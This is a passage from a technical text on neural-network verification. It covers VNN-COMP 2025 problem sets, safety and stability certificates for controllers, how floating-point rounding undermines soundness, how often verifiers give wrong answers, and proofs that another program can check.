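### Other networks with few inputs

The 2025 competition had several more problem sets in which each network has only a few inputs, or could be rewritten to have only a few. The last column leaves out SobolBox, whose "no violation" answers aren't proofs.

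| Problem set | Inputs | Region covered by each problem | True / false | Tools that solved every problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLLVerifyBench | 2 | the whole square from −2 to 2 | 15 / 17 | 4 |
| cersyve | 2 to 6 | the whole bounded state space | 6 / 6 | 1 |
| LinearizeNN | 4 | one region of the state space | 59 / 1 | 5 |
| cGAN | 5 | a small range for each input | 9 / 12 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 6 | a ring around a target state | 68 / 12 | 1 |

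α,β-CROWN solved every problem in all five sets. The competition allows each set at most six hours in total, so even the problems with the longest limits have to finish within hours.

TLLVerifyBench comes closest to whole-domain verification, because every proof in it covers the network's full stated domain. Its networks are two-level lattices. They compute several linear functions of their two inputs, take the minimum within each of several groups, and output the largest of these minima. In the form used for the competition, they have 17,000 to 67 million parameters, most of them zero.

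A two-input network with millions of parameters can be easier to verify than an image classifier with a few thousand. Cutting each input into 1,000 parts gives a million sub-boxes, which a graphics processor can handle. The lattice networks also contain at most 64 different linear functions. These networks are randomly generated and their limits are random numbers, so the proofs don't establish anything about real applications.

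Some methods fail even when the network has only two inputs. NNV found all 17 violations but proved none of the 15 true properties, and nnenum proved only one.

LinearizeNN and cGAN are examples of how to verify networks that take camera images as input. The network in LinearizeNN steers an aircraft along a taxiway from an image. A second network, placed in front of it, is trained to generate that image from the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels.

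A proof then covers every image the generator can produce from inputs in the box, but not real camera images that the generator can't produce. Each LinearizeNN problem also covers only one region of the state space, where it checks that the controller stays close to a simple linear formula.

cGAN uses the same idea for images of a vehicle ahead. Its generator has one input for the distance and four for the surroundings, and the property requires a second network to estimate the distance correctly from the generated image. The largest of these networks have 68 million parameters. Three tools solved all 21 problems, but each problem allows the inputs to vary only slightly.

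### Controllers and their state space

Control systems are a natural use for exhaustive verification, because a few numbers, such as position and speed, often describe the whole state. The proof also has to cover all future time. One way to achieve this is a safety certificate, a function that marks certain states as safe. It must satisfy two conditions:

1. Every state marked safe respects the safety limits.
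2. If the current state is marked safe, the controller's next action leads to another state marked safe.

The second condition is called forward invariance. Proving it for one step is enough, because every later step also starts from a state marked safe.

For example, let $s$ be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane. Suppose a small ReLU controller changes it at each step by

$$u = \tfrac12\max(0,-s) - \tfrac12\max(0,s),$$

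and the certificate marks every state with $-1\le s\le1$ as safe. The next position is $s+u$, which equals $s/2$, so the vehicle stays in the safe set. Plain interval arithmetic puts $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5 and the next position between −1.5 and 1.5, which proves nothing. After one cut at 0, the next position lies in $[-0.5,\,1]$ on the right half and in $[-1,\,0.5]$ on the left half. Both ranges are inside the safe set, so one cut proves that the vehicle never leaves it.

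The cersyve problems have this form. Each combines the certificate, the controller, the safety limits and a model of the system's motion into one network, and the verifier must check both conditions over the entire bounded state space. Kaulen and colleagues point out that this sets the problems apart from most others in the competition, including ACAS Xu.

α,β-CROWN settled all 12 problems. Its times for individual problems were about 6 to 8.5 seconds, most of it start-up. NeuralSAT proved four of the six true properties, PyRAT proved two, and NNV and nnenum proved none, although nnenum didn't enter this set. CORA proved all six, the longest in about 48 seconds, but gave a wrong answer on one of the false ones. Six state variables are still few: a robot arm with six joints already has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint.

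A stability proof shows that the system also approaches a target state. It uses a Lyapunov function $V$ that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and that must fall at every step. In the example, $V(s)=|s|$ works because each step halves $|s|$.

Proving that $V$ decreases is hard near the target. On a sub-box $[a,b]$ with $a>0$, plain interval arithmetic bounds the next position above by $b-a/2$, while the current $V$ is at least $a$. The check succeeds only if $b-a/2<a$, or $b<1.5a$, so sub-boxes must shrink in proportion to their distance from the target. Twelve sub-boxes are enough to cover the range from 0.01 to 1, but no finite number covers the range from 0 to 1, because the decrease in $V$ shrinks to zero at the target.

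Stability problems therefore usually leave out a small region around the target. The LSNC-ReLU problems require proofs on rings where $V$ lies between two values. The system is a drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables, and a small ReLU network replaces its equations of motion. α,β-CROWN, the only entrant, proved 68 of the problems and found violations in the other 12.

A ring is only part of the region where the controller is supposed to work. Verifying larger regions can take far longer. For example, the stability proof for the quadrotor described earlier took almost a day.

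### Training a network to be easier to verify

The designer of a controller can also train the network to be easier to verify. Wang and colleagues suggested two ways in 2018. One is to add a verifier's counterexamples to the training data and train again. The other is to train on small boxes instead of single points and improve the worst value in the computed output range.

The second approach, now usually called interval bound propagation training, improves both the network's behaviour and the range that the verifier computes. It can improve the true worst case, which increases the margin, and it discourages large weights that cancel each other, which lowers the Lipschitz constant of the interval calculation.

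The worst-case number of sub-boxes from the earlier sections is the ratio $2Lw/m$ raised to the power of the number of inputs. If training halves $L$ and doubles $m$, the ratio falls by a factor of four, so with six inputs the worst-case number falls by a factor of $4^6=4{,}096$. The change in actual running time may be quite different.

The competition gives some evidence on real networks. For each of its nine control tasks, cersyve provides one certificate with only initial training and another that its developers trained further. Their toolkit includes training on difficult points and training guided by a verifier. Of the 12 problems in the competition, six were true and six were false. The further training was presumably meant to remove violations, so the certificates that received it are probably the ones that hold.

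Training only on difficult sample points is less dependable. The safeNLP problems use two small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when someone asks whether they are talking to a robot. Each sentence is represented by 30 numbers, and each box is the smallest that contains several rewordings of one sentence. The developers searched these boxes for misclassified points and trained the networks to classify them correctly. With a limit of 20 seconds per box, α,β-CROWN still found violations in 647 of the 1,080 boxes (60%) and proved the other 433. Some violations may be at points that no actual sentence produces, because each box contains much more than the rewordings that define it.

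### What an unfinished or failed proof still provides

A property that fails somewhere can still hold on most of the domain, and branch and bound can show where it holds. Wang and colleagues used ReluVal to do this on three ACAS Xu problems in which only one input varied, including the distance example described earlier. ReluVal kept splitting the domain after finding a violation, and sorted the pieces into those it proved safe, those that contain at least one violation, and those it couldn't decide.

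| Varying input | Proved safe | Contain a violation | Undecided | Share proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, 400 to 10,000 ft | 163,915 | 98,229 | 1 | 62.5% |
| Direction, −0.2 to 0 rad | 14,645 | 18,121 | 2 | 44.7% |
| Direction, −0.1 to 0.1 rad | 15,029 | 17,738 | 1 | 45.9% |

If the pieces are equally long, the safe part of the range is at least as large as these shares. It may be larger, because a piece that contains a violation may also contain acceptable inputs. A designer could use the network only in the proved parts and switch to another controller elsewhere.

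The few undecided pieces probably each contain a boundary between safe and unsafe inputs. The first and third problems each have one boundary and one undecided piece. In the second, the unsafe inputs form two ranges, from −0.2 to −0.186 and from −0.103 to 0, which gives two boundaries and two undecided pieces.

With more inputs, the boundary is a surface and touches many more pieces. If the surface is flat and parallel to a face of the box, a verifier that cuts each of five inputs into $N$ parts leaves about $N^4$ pieces undecided, or $1/N$ of the total. At $N=10$ it decides 90% of the volume and leaves 10,000 pieces undecided, and at $N=100$ it decides 99% and leaves 100 million. A verifier can therefore settle most of the domain with fairly little computation even when it can't feasibly settle all of it.

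Other tools are designed to produce this kind of result. BernBRS, described earlier, returns an inner set of inputs that all lead to the required outputs. PREMAP also approximates the set of such inputs and measures the share of the input volume that it covers.

### Checking a finite set of inputs

Some tools test a finite set of noise values instead of continuous boxes. FANNet tests a network on every combination of these values with a model checker, a program that explores all the states a system can reach. Naseer and colleagues added input segmentation, which divides the input range into parts that the checker can examine separately, and report up to 8,000 times less overhead than FANNet.

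This speed-up isn't comparable with those of ReluVal or α,β-CROWN, because the two kinds of tool check different sets of inputs. Suppose each of five inputs can change by a whole number of per cent from −10 to 10. Each input then has 21 possible values, which gives $21^5$, or about 4.1 million, combinations. Checking them all proves the property for those combinations, but not for a change of 2.5%, for example. The narrow spike described at the start could lie between two neighbouring values without affecting any of the 4.1 million results.

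If the inputs are whole numbers, however, testing a finite number of them can cover the whole domain. A digital image normally stores each pixel as one of 256 values. Allowing five pixels to change by at most 1 gives $3^5=243$ images, which take a fraction of a second to test. Allowing all 784 pixels of a handwritten digit to change by at most 1 gives about $10^{374}$ images, and a range calculation over the box is the only practical way to cover them.

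### Why image classifiers are different

ReluVal's results on handwritten digits cover only boxes around chosen test images. Wang and colleagues state in their introduction that ReluVal verified 39.4% of 5,000 images with changes of up to 5 per pixel, but in their evaluation they describe 1,000 images and five limits, from 1 to 5. The figures agree if "5,000 images" means 1,000 images at each of the five limits, in which case ReluVal would have proved 1,970 of 5,000 cases. The two smallest limits account for 1,677 of these, leaving 293 of 3,000, or about 10%, for limits of 3 to 5.

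Current verifiers can handle much larger networks. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on four image problem sets from the 2025 competition. The time limit was 100 seconds per problem, except for VGGNet-16.

| Problem set | Largest network | Problems | Proved | Violations found | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 3.8 million parameters | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million parameters | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 |
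| Vision transformers | 76,000 parameters | 200 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGGNet-16 | 138 million parameters | 18 | 17 | 1 | 0 |

The α,β-CROWN team proposed the first three sets and left out problems that a single CROWN-style calculation could prove, so the share of proofs would probably be higher on randomly chosen images. The VGGNet-16 problems range from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values, so that result may be less impressive than it looks. Here too, the number of inputs that vary matters more than the number of parameters.

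All these proofs are local. The vision transformers classify images with 3,072 colour values, and each value may change by $1/255$ of its full range in either direction. A box of this size occupies at most

$$\left(\tfrac{2}{255}\right)^{3072} \approx 10^{-6468}$$

of the space of all possible images. For ReluVal's handwritten digits with changes of up to 1, the share is about $10^{-1651}$. A proof for every image in the test set, or for every photograph ever taken, would still cover practically none of the domain.

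Even with faster computers, it would be unclear what to prove about an image classifier over its whole input domain, because almost every possible image is meaningless noise, for which no label is right or wrong. An ACAS Xu property, by contrast, can state which advisories are acceptable for any distance, angle and speed.

Robustness, the usual substitute for checking that labels are correct, can't hold everywhere either. If a network labels one image as a 3 and another as an 8, the label must change somewhere as the first image gradually fades into the second. At that point, an arbitrarily small change to the image can change the label. Every classifier that uses more than one label therefore violates robustness somewhere in its domain.

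## What does a completed proof guarantee?

A completed proof guarantees that the network satisfies the specified property at every point of the input box, provided the verifier has no bugs and handles rounding correctly. The guarantee covers the network as a mathematical function of real numbers. The deployed program rounds its numbers, so it can behave differently.

### One bad sub-box is enough

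A proof by input splitting is incomplete while any sub-box is undecided. If a verifier runs out of time with one sub-box left, that sub-box may still contain a violation. ReluVal reports a timeout in this case.

The sub-boxes must also cover the whole input box, and careless rounding can leave gaps. Suppose a program cuts the range from 0 to 1 into ten parts by repeatedly adding 0.1. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, ten additions give 0.9999999999999999, so the last part stops just short of 1 and the proof leaves out the point $x=1$. This matters because a network's worst output is often at a corner of the box, as in the steering example. ReluVal uses the same midpoint as the upper limit of one half and the lower limit of the other, so rounding the midpoint leaves no gap between them.

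The limits of the input box need the same care. ACAS Xu property 1 applies to intruders at least 55,947.691 feet away. The nearest 32-bit floating-point number is about 55,947.6914, so a box that began there would leave out a strip 0.0004 feet wide. The verifier has to round this limit down instead.

### Rounding

Computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits (about 7 in the 32-bit format and 16 in the 64-bit format). Wang and colleagues illustrate the danger of rounding with a neuron whose values lie between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002. If the arithmetic keeps only seven decimal places, both limits become 0. The next layer multiplies the neuron's value by 1,000, so the correct range is $[0.00001,\,0.00002]$, but the verifier computes $[0,0]$. It would then wrongly conclude that the output never exceeds 0.000015.

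A 32-bit floating-point number can hold 0.00000001, because the format stores digits starting from the first nonzero one. But a program can lose a number that small when adding it to a much larger one. Just above 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000012 apart, so $1+0.00000001$ rounds to 1, and subtracting 1 then leaves 0.

ReluVal prevents this with outward rounding, which always rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. If the neuron computes $(1+x)-1$ for $x$ between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, outward rounding gives $[0,\,0.00000012]$, and multiplying by 1,000 gives $[0,\,0.00012]$. The final range contains the true range but is about 12 times as wide.

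Outward rounding therefore mainly reduces precision, and cutting the box can't fully recover it. The theorem that ranges converge as sub-boxes shrink assumes exact arithmetic. With rounding, the ranges stop narrowing once the rounding error outweighs what another cut removes. The sub-boxes also have a minimum size, since a verifier can halve the range from 1 to 2 only 23 times before its endpoints are adjacent 32-bit floating-point numbers. Wang and colleagues found 32-bit arithmetic precise enough for the ACAS Xu networks. Switching to 64 bits would make the rounding errors about 500 million times smaller.

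Wang and colleagues also report that Reluplex found false counterexamples on two ACAS Xu networks, which they attribute to rounding. They left both networks out of their comparison on property 2 and state that neither violates it. A false counterexample is fairly harmless because anyone can run the network on the reported input and see that the output is acceptable, but a false proof is much harder to notice.

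### From real numbers to a running program

Outward rounding makes a proof correct for the network over the real numbers. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, argue that this is the wrong target because people rely on the deployed program. They call a verifier practically sound if its ranges contain every output the program can produce.

The difficulty is that the order of floating-point additions affects the result. From $2^{53}$ upwards, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are 2 apart, so adding 1 to $2^{53}$ gives $2^{53}$ again. Consider the same four numbers in two orders:

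$$1+1+2^{53}-2^{53}=2, \qquad 2^{53}+1+1-2^{53}=0.$$

A verifier that adds in the first order gets the range $[2,2]$. Outward rounding doesn't widen it, because every step is exact. If the deployed program adds in the second order, its output is 0, which lies outside that range. A verifier that used the second order would get $[0,4]$, which contains both 0 and 2.

Szász and colleagues prove that the range computed by interval arithmetic with outward rounding always contains the real-number result, and that it contains the program's result if both add in the same order. If the program may add in any order, its result falls outside the verifier's range for some inputs. Symbolic methods such as CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness, because they evaluate their final formulas with interval arithmetic. Sorting the numbers first doesn't solve the problem, and Szász and colleagues suspect that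 finding the order that gives the smallest result is NP-hard.

The order of additions depends on the processor, the software library and how many inputs the program handles at once. A graphics processor may divide a long sum among its units, so the order can change from one run to the next.

Szász and colleagues altered a handwritten-digit classifier so that its behaviour depended on the arithmetic precision or the order of additions. The altered networks classified either 98.11% or 0.11% of the test images correctly, depending on where and how they ran. On the same graphics processor, one changed from 0.11% to 98.11% when the batch size rose from 1 to 10. All eight verifiers they tested missed the network that was sensitive to precision.

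These networks were deliberately designed to fail, so the result matters most to someone verifying a network from an untrusted source. Rounding usually changes an ordinary network's output very little, so a proof with a comfortable margin should still hold.

A proof with almost no margin may not hold when the network runs, because of rounding errors. Jia and Rinard (2020) showed this in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, using image classifiers that nobody had tampered with. They adjusted the brightness of 64 images until a complete verifier, MIPVerify, could only just prove that small changes would not alter the label. They then looked for a permitted change that altered the label when the program ran. Across five ways of running each network, they succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. The success rate was highest for Winograd convolution, a fast method with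 larger rounding errors.

Over-approximation happens to give some protection here. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the 32 adjusted ones, because its ranges were too loose to prove a property with almost no margin. Branch and bound gradually removes this protection, since each split tightens the ranges. Jia and Rinard also constructed a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

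### What the remedies cost

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger box than necessary, or requiring a small margin, guarantees nothing by itself, because a network's weights can magnify rounding errors by any factor. The margin has to exceed a proven bound on the error.

Numerical analysis provides such a limit for ordinary sums. When a program adds $n$ numbers in any order, rounding to the nearest value each time, the error is at most

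$$(n-1)\,u\,\big(|x_1|+\dots+|x_n|\big),$$

where $u$ is about $6\times10^{-8}$ for 32-bit numbers and $10^{-16}$ for 64-bit ones. For a neuron with 50 inputs, this is about three millionths of the sum of the absolute values, so a verifier could widen each range by that much at little cost. In the example with $2^{53}$, the limit is about 6, and the range $[2,2]$ becomes $[-4,8]$, which includes the program's 0. But the formula doesn't cover Winograd convolution, and it needs a different $u$ if the hardware uses lower precision.

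Engineers could also fix every detail of the deployed program in advance. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions of this kind. If the program always adds in the same order, with known precision and rounding rules, interval arithmetic that follows the same steps is sound for it. But the engineers can then no longer choose whichever library is fastest, and they have to repeat the proof when they change the processor.

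Exact arithmetic would remove rounding from the verifier, but Jia and Rinard doubt that exact solvers would be fast enough. The proof would also apply only to a network run in exact arithmetic, which no deep-learning library they knew of supported.

The cleanest solution may be to change the network, for example to use fixed-point arithmetic, where every number is a whole multiple of a fixed step and additions give the same result in any order unless a number grows too large for its format. Jia and Rinard describe a similar method for ordinary hardware. If all neuron values and weights are multiples of 1/16, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the rounding error stays below 1/512, the program can recover the exact sum by rounding to the nearest multiple of 1/256. The designer has to train a network that works with these coarser values, and the verifier has to account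 for the extra rounding steps between layers. In 2020, Jia and Rinard wrote that there had been relatively little research on training and verifying such networks.

### How often verifiers are wrong

Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. The VNN-COMP competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one, so guessing raises a verifier's expected score only if it is right more than about 94% of the time.

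The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. When one tool reports a counterexample and another claims a proof, the organisers run the network on the counterexample. If the output violates the property, the tools that claimed a proof lose points.

In the 2025 competition, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another. Kaulen and colleagues therefore scored the results twice. They first required each counterexample to violate the property on their own machine with no tolerance, and then allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. In the table, which covers the main track, wrong answers include reported violations without a valid counterexample.

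| Tool | Answers | Wrong, exact check | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,442 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 1,874 | 2 | 20 |
| nnenum | 1,596 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 1,494 | 55 | 437 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 0 | 19 |

SobolBox relies on sampling, so its errors are expected. The other six tools gave 11,680 answers, of which 7 were counted as wrong under the exact check and 58 (about 0.5%) with the tolerance. Some of the 58 may be correct, because a counterexample that only comes within $10^{-6}$ of violating a property doesn't disprove it. But 30 of them appear to come from SoundnessBench, where every property is false. NeuralSAT reported 12 of those properties as proved and CORA reported 18, and neither tool lost points under the exact check.

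The tolerance also moved NNV from first place under the exact check to last place on the CIFAR-100 image problems. NNV had declared 190 properties proved, and 19 of these counted as wrong with the tolerance. Its developers had added a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, which may explain these errors.

The true number of false proofs could be higher, because the organisers can detect one only if they know the answer or another tool finds a counterexample. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, report that the rival α,β-CROWN team helped uncover false proofs by Marabou on vision transformers. Marabou had passed the problems to Gurobi, which sometimes reported that no violation was possible when one was expected.

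### Proofs that another program can check

Others can easily check a counterexample, but they have nothing to check when a verifier reports only "proved". Kaulen and colleagues mention growing research on verifiers that produce checkable proofs, and the competition aims to require such proofs in the longer term.

For input splitting, such a proof could be a list of cuts that records which input was cut and where. A separate program would repeat the cuts from the original input box, which ensures that the sub-boxes cover the whole input box, and then recompute the output range on each final sub-box with outward rounding. ReluVal's proof of property 1 on one ACAS Xu network ended with 621,592 sub-boxes, so at five bytes per cut the list would take about 3 megabytes.

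The checker would need roughly half as many range calculations as the verifier, because it could skip the larger boxes that the verifier had to cut. It also wouldn't have to choose cuts or search for good slopes, since the proof could include them, so it could be much shorter than the verifier and easier to inspect for bugs. An error in an external solver like Gurobi would no longer matter, because the checker would reject the faulty proof. However, a checker that assumes real-number arithmetic still doesn't establish how the deployed program behaves.

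### What the property leaves out

Even a correct proof covers only the property as written. For example, Property 1 applies only when the aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or faster and the intruder is distant and flies at no more than 60 feet per second. A proof of Property 1 therefore guarantees nothing about an aircraft flying at 1,144 feet per second.

The property also requires only that the score for "clear of conflict" be at most 1,500. The network advises the action with the lowest score, so a network that gave "clear of conflict" 1,400 and a strong left turn 1,300 would satisfy the property and still advise an unnecessary turn.

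Mistakes in writing the property can make a proof weaker than it looks. A proof that a classifier labels every image in a box as a 3 has to rule out the nine other digits. If the property omits the 8, the verifier may prove it even though the network labels some images in the box as 8s. If an input's lower limit is accidentally larger than its upper limit, the box is empty and every property holds on it.

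The input limits also apply to the numbers the network receives, which may differ from the real distances and speeds. Property 3 covers intruders between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away. If the sensor can be wrong by 100 feet, the verifier has to check readings from 1,400 to 1,900 feet to cover the same encounters. The property concerns a single piece of advice, so proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how both move afterwards.
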